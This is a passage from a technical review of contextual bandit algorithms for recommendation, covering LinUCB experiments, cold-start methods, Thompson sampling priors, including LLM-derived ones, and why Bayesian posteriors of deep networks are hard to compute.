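With all the data, LinUCB's advantage in deployment came almost entirely from the features. Epsilon-greedy scored 1.769 with the same disjoint model, close to LinUCB's 1.795, and 1.739 with the hybrid model, slightly ahead of LinUCB. The confidence bound helped in the learning bucket, where disjoint LinUCB scored 1.647 and epsilon-greedy with the same model scored only 1.309 because it showed random articles so often.

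With 1% of the data, the confidence bound mattered in deployment as well. Adding it to an algorithm without features raised the click-through rate by 10%, and giving epsilon-greedy the hybrid model raised it by 9%. Hybrid LinUCB, which has both, raised it by 20% in deployment and 27% in the learning bucket.

### Why the hybrid model wins when data are scarce

If the pool held 20 articles, the 1% setting left about 18,000 events to learn from in the week, or roughly 130 a day for each article. These were too few for the disjoint model to estimate six weights per article well, and its click-through rate was only 2% higher than that of UCB without features. The hybrid model also used 36 shared coefficients, which it estimated from all 18,000 events.

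With all the data, each article gets about 13,000 events a day, enough to estimate the article's own weights well, so the shared coefficients add little. That explains why the hybrid loses its advantage but not why it ends up 4% behind, since it can represent everything the disjoint model can. The cause may be the exploration setting, which the researchers tuned on a single day. It may also be chance, since each figure comes from a single run and epsilon-greedy did slightly better with 20% of the data than with 30%. The reversal is more credible than any single figure, because the disjoint model leads at all three larger data sizes and the hybrid at all three smaller ones.

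### How far the test resembles cold start

Thinning the data makes every article equally unfamiliar, whereas in a real service a new item competes with items that have long records and may never be shown. Yahoo's editors refreshed the article pool every hour, so the log includes cases of item cold start, but the published click-through rates average over new and old articles.

The test provides even less evidence about new users. Most of the raw user features summarised past behaviour on Yahoo's sites, which new users do not have. The site could at best assign them to a cluster by age, gender and location, and Li and colleagues do not report a separate click-through rate for them. The clusters also depended on random traffic from eight months earlier, which a new service would not have.

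### UCB with a biased warm start

Older data can give new articles a warm start, an initial estimate from a model fitted in advance. Li and colleagues tried this on their tuning data. They estimated each article's overall click-through rate online and added a correction for the user's tastes from a model fitted to the previous September's traffic. In the learning bucket, the correction helped UCB pick attractive articles from the start, but it did not help UCB find the best articles for deployment. The results were also less stable than those of algorithms that learned users' tastes online. Li and colleagues left the warm-start versions out of the main test.

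UCB has difficulty correcting a bias in its starting values because it relies on its confidence interval for exploration. Suppose the old model wrongly lowers an article's score by three percentage points for one cluster of users. UCB's exploration bonus covers only the uncertainty about the article's overall click-through rate, so the bonus shrinks as other users see the article, but the three-point error remains.

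*Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) addresses the general problem by accounting for direction when measuring the bias of old data. For example, old data may be reliable about age differences but out of date about interest in sports. Thompson sampling instead uses its prior to incorporate starting information.

### New users and items that cannot repeat

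When a new user joins an established service, the service can estimate each item's features from other people's ratings, but it doesn't know the weights that describe this user's tastes. LinUCB then needs only one matrix A and one vector b for the user, and each response helps predict how the user will react to all the other items.

LinUCB has little time to learn about a new user, and many services cannot show the same item twice. A clothing service does not resend a shirt the customer has returned, and some dating sites avoid showing the same person again. Korkut and Li (2021), in *Disposable Linear Bandits for Online Recommendations*, simulated this situation with 5,000 items, 15 features and between 50 and 200 recommendations per user. After 200 recommendations, LinUCB's regret was 53% of the greedy policy's when items could repeat and 90% when each item could appear only once.

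A likely reason is that exploration helps less when an item cannot be recommended to the same user twice. An excellent find would otherwise improve every later round, but under this rule it helps only through similar items that the user has not yet seen. The rule also forces the greedy policy to keep trying new items, so it cannot get stuck on a single mediocre one.

Korkut and Li therefore changed LinUCB's objective from finding the item with the highest plausible reward to finding the set of items, one for each remaining round, with the highest plausible total reward. Searching all such sets would take too long, so they use a shortcut that adds a bonus for items with many similar items not yet shown, because trying an unusual item gives the system little information it can use later.

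With the best of three exploration settings for each algorithm, the regrets compared with the greedy policy were:

| Recommendations per user | LinUCB | Korkut and Li's method |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 94% | 88% |
| 100 | 88% | 79% |
| 200 | 90% | 83% |

The gains over greedy are modest, and smallest for the users with the fewest recommendations. They may also be smaller in real services, because the data were synthetic and the algorithms were given the exact item features. The new method was also given the number of recommendations remaining, which a real service can't know because users leave without warning.

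### Exploring features before items

Another way to learn quickly about a new user is to find out which kinds of item the person likes before choosing among thousands of titles. Zhu, An and Ji (2026), in *Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions*, based an algorithm on a behavioural study in which people tested one aspect of a problem at a time. The algorithm, TDGE, first uses a language model to group item tags with similar meanings into dimensions such as genre or mood. Each recommendation then has three stages:

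1. One bandit algorithm picks a few promising dimensions.
2. A second picks tags within those dimensions, and the system shortlists up to ten items that carry them.
3. A third picks one item from the shortlist.

The user's response updates all three, so a good rating for one dark comedy also raises the scores of its tags and their dimensions.

The researchers gave 100 held-out users ten recommendations each and started every user from the average profile of the training users. This is closer to true user cold start than the Yahoo test, because the system had no personal history for these users. The table shows the average regret at the tenth recommendation, with and without TDGE, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. NeuralUCB and NeuralTS both replace the linear model with a neural network, but NeuralUCB explores using confidence bounds and NeuralTS uses Thompson sampling.

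| Dataset | LinUCB | NeuralUCB | NeuralTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 0.234 → 0.080 | 0.239 → 0.060 | 0.236 → 0.078 |
| Last.fm (music) | 0.260 → 0.260\* | 0.239 → 0.214 | 0.240 → 0.212\* |
| Amazon (beauty products) | 0.137 → 0.140\* | 0.099 → 0.065 | 0.104 → 0.061 |

\* Difference not statistically significant over five runs.

TDGE cut LinUCB's regret by 66% on the film dataset but made no clear difference on the music and beauty datasets. It cut the neural models' regret by between 10.5% and 74.9%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a linear model may be too simple for the music and beauty data. The results without TDGE fit that explanation, since LinUCB did about as well as the neural models on films and worse on the other two datasets.

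The result for films depended heavily on the tags. Grouping the films directly, instead of grouping their tags, gave LinUCB a regret of 0.219, nearly as high as without any grouping. The benefit comes partly from a better shortlist and partly from better exploration within it.

The simulation allowed repeat recommendations, so an algorithm that found one good film early could keep recommending it until the tenth round. In Korkut and Li's simulations, forbidding repeats removed most of LinUCB's advantage over the greedy policy, so TDGE's gains might also be smaller on a service that never recommends the same film twice.

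### When varied users make exploration unnecessary

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved that a greedy policy sometimes needs no deliberate exploration. Their main result covers two arms, each with its own linear weights, and a stream of independent users. It relies on a condition called covariate diversity, which concerns the average of xx' over all users, where x is a user's feature vector and users with x'u < 0 count as zero. The smallest eigenvalue of this average must be above the same fixed positive number for every vector u. This means that the users on each side of any hyperplane through the origin must have feature vectors that span the feature space.

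The proof has three steps:

1. A greedy policy shows arm 1 when x'(theta₁ − theta₂) is positive, which is exactly such a cut. Each arm therefore gets at least a fixed share of the users, however wrong the current estimates are.
2. Those users cover every direction, so the data on each arm grow in proportion to the number of rounds t in every direction. The errors in the weights then shrink roughly as 1/√t.
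3. With small errors, the policy makes mistakes only for users who are almost indifferent between the arms. If such users are not unusually common, both their share and the loss per mistake shrink as 1/√t. The expected loss in round t is then about 1/t, and these losses add up to about log T.

No algorithm can improve on log T by more than a constant factor in this setting.

The argument fails for new items on a news site for several reasons. Most click models include a constant feature, as Yahoo's did, and Bastani and colleagues note that this violates the condition. With features (1, s) and u = (−1, 0), x'u is −1 for everyone, so no users fall on the other side of the cut. An established article can have a positive estimate for every kind of user. A new article that starts at zero then loses to it for every user, however varied the audience is.

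The guarantee also does not extend beyond two arms. Suppose the model has no constant term, its only feature s ranges from −1 to 1, and two established articles have predicted rewards of s and −s. One of these predictions is positive for every user except those with s exactly zero, so a new article with an estimated reward of zero would almost never appear.

Bastani and colleagues show that the greedy policy can succeed with some probability in these cases. Their lower bound on this probability rises with the number of initial random showings per arm and falls as the number of arms or the noise increases. A site with many articles, rare clicks and little initial data on each article has the worst combination of these factors.

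Their remedy is Greedy-First, which starts greedily and checks whether each arm's data are growing fast enough in every direction. If they aren't, it switches to an algorithm that explores. However, the theory assumes all the arms are present from the start. If the check were applied literally to a news site, it would fail as soon as editors added an article, because a new article has no data.

Experiments seem to favour the greedy policy more than this analysis suggests. In *Exploitation Over Exploration*, Pires, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) compared linear bandits on a range of recommendation datasets. A purely greedy model matched or beat the exploring versions on 89% of the datasets. But they argue that the usual offline tests are biased against exploration, because logs contain no responses to items the original system never showed, so an algorithm gets no credit for discovering them.

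Exploration helped on Yahoo's random log, which does not have that bias. As Li and colleagues increased exploration on their tuning data, click-through rates in the learning bucket often rose and then fell. With too little exploration, the algorithms failed to find the good articles.

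## Thompson sampling and the choice of prior

Thompson sampling draws from a posterior that has an exact formula in two common models, separate click-through rates with a Beta prior and linear regression with a normal prior. In both, the prior lets the system use what it knows about a new item or user before anyone has responded.

### Clicks with a Beta prior

Without features, each item has a single unknown click-through rate p. A Beta(a, b) distribution over p has a density proportional to p^(a−1) (1−p)^(b−1) and a mean of a/(a + b). A click multiplies this density by p, and a showing without a click multiplies it by 1 − p. The posterior is therefore another Beta distribution, and updating it only requires counting. Each round has three steps:

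1. For every item, draw a rate from Beta(a + clicks, b + showings without a click).
2. Show the item with the highest draw.
3. Add one to that item's count of clicks or of showings without a click.

A Beta(a, b) prior acts like a + b imaginary showings, of which a led to a click and b did not. Beta(1, 1) is the flat prior, which treats every click rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

The choice of prior matters most when data are scarce. Suppose an established item has a long record and a click rate of 12%, and a newer item has one click in 10 showings. With a flat prior, the newer item has the higher draw in 61% of rounds. With a Beta(1, 19) prior, which has a mean of 5% and the weight of 20 showings, it has the higher draw in only 12% of rounds.

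### Linear regression with a normal prior

With features, suppose the weights theta have a normal prior with mean zero and covariance v² times the identity matrix, and each reward is x'theta plus normal noise with variance v². Up to a constant, the log of the posterior density is −1/(2v²) times the sum of squared prediction errors plus the squared length of theta. Ridge regression minimises the same quantity, so the posterior peaks at LinUCB's estimate. Because the quantity is quadratic in theta, the posterior is normal:

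theta ~ N(A⁻¹b, v²A⁻¹)

Here A and b are the same running statistics that LinUCB keeps. The reward that a draw predicts for features x has mean x'A⁻¹b and standard deviation v√(x'A⁻¹x). In the disjoint model, each arm's score is therefore

x'A⁻¹b + v z √(x'A⁻¹x)

where z is a new standard normal number for each arm in each round. LinUCB has the constant alpha in place of v times z. A service that runs disjoint LinUCB can thus switch to Thompson sampling by changing one line of code, at almost no extra computing cost.

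Using a prior with mean m and covariance v²S changes the starting values to S⁻¹ for A and S⁻¹m for b, but not the updates.

### The two-article example with random draws

In the LinUCB example, sports readers had clicked on an established article 5 times in 10 showings and other visitors 2 times in 10, and editors then added a new article. The table gives the probability that the new article's draw is higher than the established article's when v is 1. Here, only sports readers have seen the new article, none of them clicked, and the established article's record stays the same.

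| Visitor | New article, not yet shown | After two showings | After ten showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports reader | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Other visitor | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

For a sports reader, the new article's draw starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, and the established article's draw has a mean of 0.473 and a variance of 0.092. The new article's draw minus the established article's has a mean of −0.473 and a standard deviation of 1.446, so Thompson sampling shows the new article with probability 0.37. LinUCB with alpha at 1 showed the new article to the first two sports readers and then switched back. Thompson sampling reduces the new article's share gradually, and still shows it to about one sports reader in seven after ten failures. Both methods learn little about other visitors from sports readers.

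A smaller v reduces exploration. With v at 0.5, the first probability falls from 0.37 to 0.26. A more informative prior also changes the probabilities. Suppose similar articles suggest weights of about (0.2, 0.2), and the system builds this guess into the prior by starting A at five times the identity matrix and b at (1, 1). The new article's first estimate for a sports reader is then 0.4 instead of 0, and its draw is higher with probability 0.46.

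### Batched and delayed feedback

Thompson sampling makes a new draw for each visitor. If 1,000 sports readers arrive before the first update, about 370 see the new article and 630 see the established one, whereas LinUCB would show all of them the new one. The service therefore gathers data on both articles, and if the new one is poor, the loss from the batch is roughly 37% of what it would be under LinUCB. A service that made only one draw per batch would lose this benefit, because every sports reader would see the same article.

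Chapelle and Li provided much of the early evidence in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* (2011). They simulated a pool of ten items in which a new item replaced an old one about once every 1,000 rounds. The table shows the average regret after a million rounds.

| Rounds between updates | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,145 | 9,105 |
| 32 | 28,148 | 9,451 |
| 100 | 37,141 | 11,550 |
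| 1,000 | 226,220 | 59,256 |

Thompson sampling had lower regret than UCB even without a delay, perhaps partly because the UCB bonus came from a theoretical bound and was not tuned. UCB's regret rose from 2.7 to 3.8 times that of Thompson sampling as the delay increased, which is better evidence about the effect of delay.

Chapelle and Li also replayed 34 million random events from Yahoo's front page, with updates arriving 10, 30 or 60 minutes late. UCB did well with the shortest delay but much worse with longer ones, and at 60 minutes Thompson sampling was significantly better than the other methods. In a third test, with real advertisements, simulated clicks and hourly updates, the regret was 3.7% for Thompson sampling, 4.1% for LinUCB and 5.0% for a greedy policy, each at its best setting. Both tests used logistic regression, whose posterior can't be computed exactly, so Chapelle and Li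 sampled from a normal approximation.

Thompson sampling did best in the advertising test when the standard deviation of the posterior was halved. In a separate simulation, narrowing the posterior often lowered regret but led to very large regret in a few runs. A narrower posterior makes it more likely that a good item with an unlucky start will not be shown for a long time.

### The regret bound

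In *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, Agrawal and Goyal (2012) proved the first regret bound for Thompson sampling with features. In their model, all arms share one weight vector. Regret grows no faster than the smaller of d^(3/2) √T and d √(T log K), up to further logarithmic factors. The d^(3/2) √T bound is about √d times the bound for LinUCB.

LinUCB's proof relies on the best item's score being at least as high as its true reward. Thompson sampling's random draw can fall below that reward, so Agrawal and Goyal needed a different argument. In each round, they divide the items into those that are clearly worse than the best one, relative to the uncertainty about them, and the rest. The algorithm rarely picks a clearly worse item, because its estimate is already accurate enough. Picking any other item loses at most a multiple of that item's uncertainty in reward,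 and this uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. The algorithm picks one of these other items with at least a constant probability, so it keeps learning.

The extra √d comes from the random draw. A random vector in d dimensions typically lands about √d standard deviations from its mean, so the proof has to allow for larger errors. When the number of arms, K, is small, only K scores matter, so √(log K) replaces this factor.

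The bound requires expected reward to be linear and the noise to be limited, but the rewards need not be normally distributed. It also requires a large v. With six features, a million rounds and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives a v of about 15, far more than the 1 in the example. Engineers therefore tune v, as they tune alpha.

### What a wrong prior costs

*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) notes that the standard regret bounds assume diffuse priors, which make the algorithm explore every arm enough. The bounds are therefore of little use for informative priors. A recommender's prior can make it explore too little or too much.

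A flat prior favors new articles too much when clicks are rare. Suppose an established article has a known click-through rate of 4%. The rate sampled for a new article with a flat prior is higher than that in 96% of rounds. After 20 showings without a click, it is still higher in 42% of rounds, and after 50, in 12%. With one new article and immediate updates, this wastes relatively few showings. But if 100 new articles arrive together and nobody clicks on any of them, the established article gets half of the rounds only after about 12,000 showings of the new ones.

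A tight prior can have the opposite effect. Beta(1, 49) and Beta(100, 4900) both have a mean of 2%. A new article with the first prior beats the established one in 14% of rounds. With the second, the probability is below one in a trillion, so the system would practically never show it, even if its true rate were 5%.

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, measured this asymmetry in a problem with two arms and two candidate models. Suppose one item is known to earn a click half the time, and the other is either slightly better or slightly worse. If the other item is better but the prior gives that possibility only a small probability p, Thompson sampling at first shows that item in about a fraction p of rounds. Only those rounds provide information, so learning takes about 1/p times as long.

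"On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling" proves that the worst-case regret over T rounds is proportional to √(T/p) when p, the prior probability of the true model, is small, and to √((1−p)T) when p is close to 1. Ignoring constant factors, a prior that gives the true model a probability of 1% leads to a regret of 10√T, and one that gives it 99% leads to 0.1√T. A confident but wrong prior can therefore add much more regret than a correct one would save.

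A slightly wrong prior does limited harm over a short period. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) bounds the lost reward by 2T²B times the total variation distance between the true and assumed priors, where T is the number of recommendations and B is the largest possible gap between the arms' expected rewards. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event. If this distance is 1%, the loss over ten recommendations is at most 2B, out of a possible 10B. By 100 recommendations, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss, so it no longer provides a guarantee.

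### Setting the prior from a target share

Zhao and Zhao's Dynamic Prior method derives a new item's prior from the amount of exploration that a service wants. It sets the prior so that the new item's draw has a chosen probability, such as 10%, of beating the current best item's draw.

Suppose the best item has n showings and an observed rate of p. The new item's prior is Beta(mq, m(1−q)), which has mean q and the weight of m showings. The service chooses m as a fraction r of n and must find q. To keep the comparison fair, the method adds the same prior to the best item's data. With large counts, both draws are roughly normal:

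- The new item's draw has mean q and variance q(1−q)/m.
- The best item's draw has mean w = (np + mq)/(n + m) and variance w(1−w)/(n + m).

The new item then wins with the target probability if

q − w = c √( q(1−q)/m + w(1−w)/(n + m) )

where c is the standard normal quantile for the target, for example −1.28 for 10% and −1.88 for 3%. Since w is a linear function of q, squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation. One solution lies below p and the other above it. For targets under 50%, the method uses the lower one.

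If the best item has a rate of 5% after 100,000 showings, then with m = 1,000 an initial traffic target of 10% gives a prior mean of 4.2%, and a target of 3% gives 3.8%. With m = 100, the prior is wider, so the 10% target requires a lower mean of 2.9%. The new item gets the same initial traffic with either value of m, but its own data outweigh the weaker prior sooner.

Zhao and Zhao tested in simulation whether the method hits its target and found an average error below one percentage point. This is accurate enough for a target of 10% but less reassuring for 1%.

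They then simulated a service with five items, whose click-through rates ranged from 5% to 9%, over ten batches of 10,000 showings each. A new item with a rate of 1% arrived at the fifth batch. The best version of the Dynamic Prior earned 8,798 clicks, 9.5% more than the 8,034 earned with a flat prior. Nearly all of this gap can come from the fifth batch, because a flat prior gives the new item about 91% of the traffic until the first update, losing roughly 730 clicks.

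A simpler rule, showing the new item in a fixed 3% of rounds for one batch and then using ordinary Thompson sampling, did almost as well. It earned 8,762 clicks, a difference well within the margin of error. The simulation also favours caution because the new item was always the worst one, so it doesn't measure how many clicks a low target would lose when the new item is the best.

The live test ran for 20 days on game thumbnails on Roblox, a gaming platform. With the Dynamic Prior, the share of showings that led to a sufficiently long play session rose by about 0.2%, which was statistically significant. The share of showings that went to thumbnails other than the eventual winner fell from 64.1% to 52.1% with a target of 3%, and to 50.6% with a target of 10%.

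However, the two systems differed in both the prior they used and the data they kept. Whenever a developer added a thumbnail, the old system deleted the data on all the existing ones and restarted every thumbnail from a flat prior. The new system kept those data, so the improvement may come more from the retained data than from the new prior.

About 72% of new thumbnails eventually became the winner, whether the prior gave them a 3% or a 10% chance of beating the current best. Either prior is therefore far too pessimistic as a forecast and is better understood as a limit on early traffic. The pessimism did no visible harm here because even 3% of the traffic brought in enough data to correct it. Roblox chose 10%, partly because developers could barely see a 3% share on their dashboards and thought the system was neglecting their new thumbnails.

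### Priors from earlier groups of users

For new users, a service can base the prior on people who joined earlier. Lebedeva, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild*, developed such a method, CohortMix-TS, for services where many users arrive together and stay only for a few weeks. It builds the prior as follows:

1. Factorise the earlier users' responses, then cluster the items into a few categories and the users into groups with similar tastes.
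2. For each group and category, calculate the past success rate.
3. Use what is known about a new user, such as a student's faculty, to estimate the probability that the user belongs to each group.
4. Average the groups' success rates with these probabilities, and use the result as the mean of a Beta prior with a fixed weight, usually ten responses.

The user's responses then update both the Beta distribution and the group probabilities. Suppose a new student has a 65% chance of belonging to a group that answers 70% of science questions correctly and a 35% chance of belonging to one that answers 40% correctly. The prior mean is 59.5%. If the student gets 3 of 10 right, the probability of the stronger group falls to 26%, which lowers the prior mean to about 48%. Combining this prior with the student's own answers gives an estimate of 39%, compared with 45% if the group probabilities were fixed.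 The full method also adjusts the groups' success rates using other new users' answers.

The benefit depends on how closely the new users resemble the old ones. The table shows how much CohortMix-TS raised the average reward per item in the first five sessions of a simulation, compared with Thompson sampling with a flat prior. Rewards range from 0 to 1.

| Weight of the prior, in responses | Old preferences uninformative | Old preferences match |
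|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 40 | 0.015 | 0.098 |

The average gain stayed positive even with uninformative history, but some users fared worse. With a prior weight of 10, the 90th-percentile regret across users was 12 points higher than with a flat prior. When the old preferences matched those of the new users, it was 20 points lower than with a flat prior. A service that doesn't know how similar its next users will be therefore has reason to keep the prior fairly weak.

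In a more realistic simulation, the researchers built priors from quiz answers given in 2024 and modelled the new users on answers from 2025. Regret over 250 questions was 37.7 with CohortMix-TS, 39.9 with a flat prior and 53.1 with random questions. CohortMix-TS therefore had only about 6% less regret than the flat prior, even though group preferences in the two years had a correlation of 0.985.

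A 25-day field test at a German university provides weaker evidence. The researchers randomly assigned 713 registered participants to CohortMix-TS or to random quiz questions. The share of correct answers improved 6.2 percentage points more with CohortMix-TS, but this figure comes from only the 52 people who answered questions both early and late and belonged to one of the four largest faculty groups. Among all 96 people with early and late answers, the difference was 3.3 points and not statistically significant. The test also had no group that used Thompson sampling with a flat prior, so it can't isolate the effect of the warm start. Since the reward was a correct answer, the system could also have earned more reward by choosing easier questions.

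### Priors predicted from item features

Data from established items can supply the prior for new ones. *BayesCNS* (Ardywibowo, Sunki and colleagues, 2024), developed at Apple, trains a neural network to predict the distribution of an item's interaction counts from features such as its text, images and category. The network outputs the two parameters of a Gamma distribution over the item's interaction rate. The Gamma serves as a prior for counts as the Beta does for clicks, so updates are still simple addition and require no posterior over the network's weights.

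BayesCNS takes a random draw from an item's distribution, and the existing ranking model scores the item using that draw in place of its past interactions. Each update also moves the parameters a fixed fraction of the way back towards the prior, so old data gradually lose their influence and the system continues to explore as tastes change.

In a one-month live test, the company added millions of new items, equal to 22.8% of the original index. Showings of new items rose 18.2% with BayesCNS and 7.6% without it, while successful searches rose 2.8% with it and 1.8% without it. Because the baseline made no special provision for new items, the test supports the system as a whole but does not show how much of the gain came from the learned prior and how much came simply from exploring.

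BayesCNS departs from standard Thompson sampling by drawing an interaction count instead of the underlying rate, so each draw includes the randomness of users' behaviour as well as the epistemic uncertainty about the rate.

*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) uses two coins to illustrate the difference between uncertainty that more data can resolve and randomness that it can't. One coin is fair, and the other always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which side. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both, yet one toss reveals which side the second coin always lands on and almost nothing about the first. An algorithm that samples only the next outcome can't distinguish the two coins, and its regret can grow linearly.

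Cai and colleagues instead train a sequence model to predict readers' responses to an article from its headline and the responses so far. For each article, the model generates all the missing responses one at a time, each conditional on those before it. The system then averages the real and generated responses and shows the article with the highest average. If the model is correct, this average is an exact posterior draw, so the headline serves as prior information without anyone having to write down a prior.

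Because the model will be imperfect in practice, the regret bound includes a penalty that depends on how much worse the model's predictions are than the best possible ones. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* extends the method to user features. Its regret bound has a similar penalty, which does not shrink as the number of rounds grows.

### Priors from language models

A language model can estimate how appealing an item is without click data from the service. Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, added such estimates to LinUCB. After each round, the model predicts the rewards of the items that were not shown, and LinUCB adds these predictions to A and b with a weight of, for example, a tenth of a real response.

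On a news dataset, regret after 100 rounds fell from 32 to 26 with a prompt about how likely the user was to click on each article. It rose to 35 with a more abstract prompt about what reward each arm would have produced. Each figure comes from a single run, so a gap of six clicks could easily be due to chance.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation*, ran a much larger test at Naver Webtoon, a Korean comics service that shows readers' comments to promote its titles. The median comment received 12 showings a week, so the prior had a strong influence. GPT-4.1 scored each comment, and the system turned the score into a Beta prior with a weight of about 40 showings. One group of users got a version that adjusted the scores for the reader's gender, a second got a version that favoured comments conveying what was distinctive about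 a title, and a third got a flat prior. Each group had about 595,000 users.

Over four weeks, the gender-based prior raised the click-through rate by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. The content-based prior lowered it by 5.7%, a statistically significant drop. The table breaks down the change by how often the system had already shown the comment.

| Earlier showings of the comment | Gender-based prior | Content-based prior |
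|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | not significant | not significant |
| 10–49 | +9.5% | +7.8% |
| 200 or more | +3.1% | −4.2% |

Lee and Kang conclude that the priors mainly speed up early learning. The breakdown needs some caution, because each prior also influenced which comments reached 10 or 200 showings, so the groups being compared contain different comments. The content-based prior's overall loss is larger than its loss among the most-shown comments, which suggests that the mix of comments changed too.

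The scores were also far too high. The prompt told the model to score typical comments between 10% and 30%, but the actual click-through rate was about 1.8%. A comment with a score of 20% and a typical record would still have an estimated rate of 7.6% after 100 showings, compared with 2.7% under the flat prior. Any benefit must therefore have come from ranking the comments, not from predicting their click-through rates. The gender-based scores tended to be higher for comments that received more clicks under the flat prior, while the content-based scores showed no clear relationship.

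## Why the posterior of a deep network cannot be computed exactly

The Beta and linear models have exact formulas for the posterior, but deep networks do not, so Thompson sampling with a deep network relies on approximations.

### The integral in Bayes' rule

Let w stand for all the weights of a network. Bayes' rule gives their posterior:

p(w | data) = p(data | w) p(w) / p(data), where p(data) = ∫ p(data | w) p(w) dw

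The numerator in Bayes' rule is easy to compute for any one setting of the weights. It is the prior density of those weights times the probability of the observed clicks under a network with those weights. The denominator is hard to compute because it adds up the numerator over every possible setting.

In linear regression, the log of the numerator in Bayes' rule is quadratic in the weights, so the numerator is a bell curve with a known integral. With even one hidden unit, the log is no longer quadratic. Suppose the unit is a ReLU, which passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero, and the network predicts w₂ max(0, w₁x). When w₁x is positive, the squared prediction error contains the term w₁²w₂²x², which is fourth degree in the weights, so the posterior is not normal. With many units, the integral has no closed form. Approximating it by adding up values on a grid is also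 infeasible. With ten values per weight, two weights need 100 evaluations, but a small network with 16,307 weights needs 10^16,307.

### Equivalent weights and separate peaks

Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes a network's weights but not its predictions. A layer of 100 units has 100! possible orders, so a network with two such layers has about 9 × 10^315 equivalent versions of every weight setting. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) notes that versions with equal prior probability also have equal posterior density. Each peak of the posterior therefore has a vast number of exact copies.

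In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves every prediction the same. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, point out that this rescaling does change the usual penalty on large weights. Rescaling therefore stretches a peak of the posterior into a ridge of uneven height.

The copies would not harm an exact sampler, since a draw from any of them gives the same predictions, but they can distort an approximation with only one peak. Suppose one hidden unit responds to sports readers and another to evening visits. In a network halfway between this one and its swapped copy, each unit responds partly to both, and the predictions may be worse than those of either network. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) shows that single-peak approximations can end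 up between equivalent peaks, which worsens both their predictions and their fit to the posterior.

Other peaks of the posterior correspond to networks that fit the data about equally well but make different predictions where data are scarce. Thompson sampling depends on these differences because they represent the epistemic uncertainty about new users and items.

### The size of the problem

Even a normal distribution around one peak is expensive. Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, used networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. With 54 inputs and 7 outputs, one per arm, such a network has 16,307 parameters:

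| Layer | Weights | Constants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 54 × 100 | 100 | 5,500 |
| Second hidden layer | 100 × 100 | 100 | 10,100 |
| Output layer | 100 × 7 | 7 | 707 |

The covariance matrix has 16,307² (about 266 million) entries, which take up roughly a gigabyte. Disjoint LinUCB with the same 54 features and 7 arms stores about 20,000 numbers in its matrices. A network with a million parameters needs a covariance matrix with 10^12 entries, which take up about four terabytes, and inverting it takes roughly 10^18 operations.

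Some sampling methods avoid the normalising integral. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves through the space of weights using only the numerator of Bayes' rule and its gradient, and its draws approach the exact posterior as it runs. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) applied it to a 20-layer image classifier, using 512 of Google's TPU chips. Each draw took 70,248 passes through about 41,000 training images. The whole run needed as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training.

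Even then, the separate runs gave consistent values for only about 91% of the predicted probabilities, and some individual weights differed greatly from run to run. Agreement on predictions matters more than agreement on weights, because a recommender uses the predictions to choose items.

A recommender would also have to repeat this computation as clicks arrive. A linear model summarizes past data in A and b, which stay the same size, and updates them after each click. A deep network generally has no such summary, so an exact update has to go back over all the data. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (2025) lists recent methods that run a Markov chain, a random walk through the weights, in every round, but these produce only approximate samples from the posterior.

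### Approximation errors and the feedback loop

Because a bandit collects its own data, an approximate posterior also determines which data arrive to correct it.

Riquelme and colleagues describe how an approximate posterior can be close to the exact one even though regret is already very large. Suppose a poor approximation leads the algorithm to show one mediocre item repeatedly. The two posteriors will become similar for that item, because it has plenty of data, and both will stay close to the prior for the others.

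One illustration of this loop used six arms and 20 features. After 500 rounds, an approximate posterior fitted to data collected using that approximation differed clearly from the exact posterior. The same kind of approximation was much closer to the exact posterior when fitted to data collected by exact Thompson sampling.

### Dropping correlations

Because the full covariance matrix is so large, many methods keep only one variance per weight. Jeon and colleagues consider such distributions a poor description of a network's uncertainty. Riquelme and colleagues tested the idea in linear bandits with 20 arms, where the exact posterior is available for comparison. They dropped the correlations in two ways:

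- **From the covariance matrix:** keep the diagonal of A⁻¹ and set everything else to zero.
- **From its inverse:** keep the diagonal of A, set everything else to zero, and then invert.

Dropping the off-diagonal entries from the covariance matrix led to very high regret when the number of features rose from 15 to 30. Dropping them from the inverse of the matrix gave lower regret than the exact posterior.

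As an extreme case, suppose a site has shown an item 3,000 times, always to users with the same feature vector, which has 30 equal entries and norm 1. The data then determine the sum of the item's 30 weights precisely but contain no information about how that sum is divided among them. The table gives the standard deviation of the predicted reward for v = 1.

| User | Exact posterior | Correlations dropped from covariance | Correlations dropped from inverse |
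|---|---|---|---|
| Same features as before | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Half of the features with the opposite sign | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

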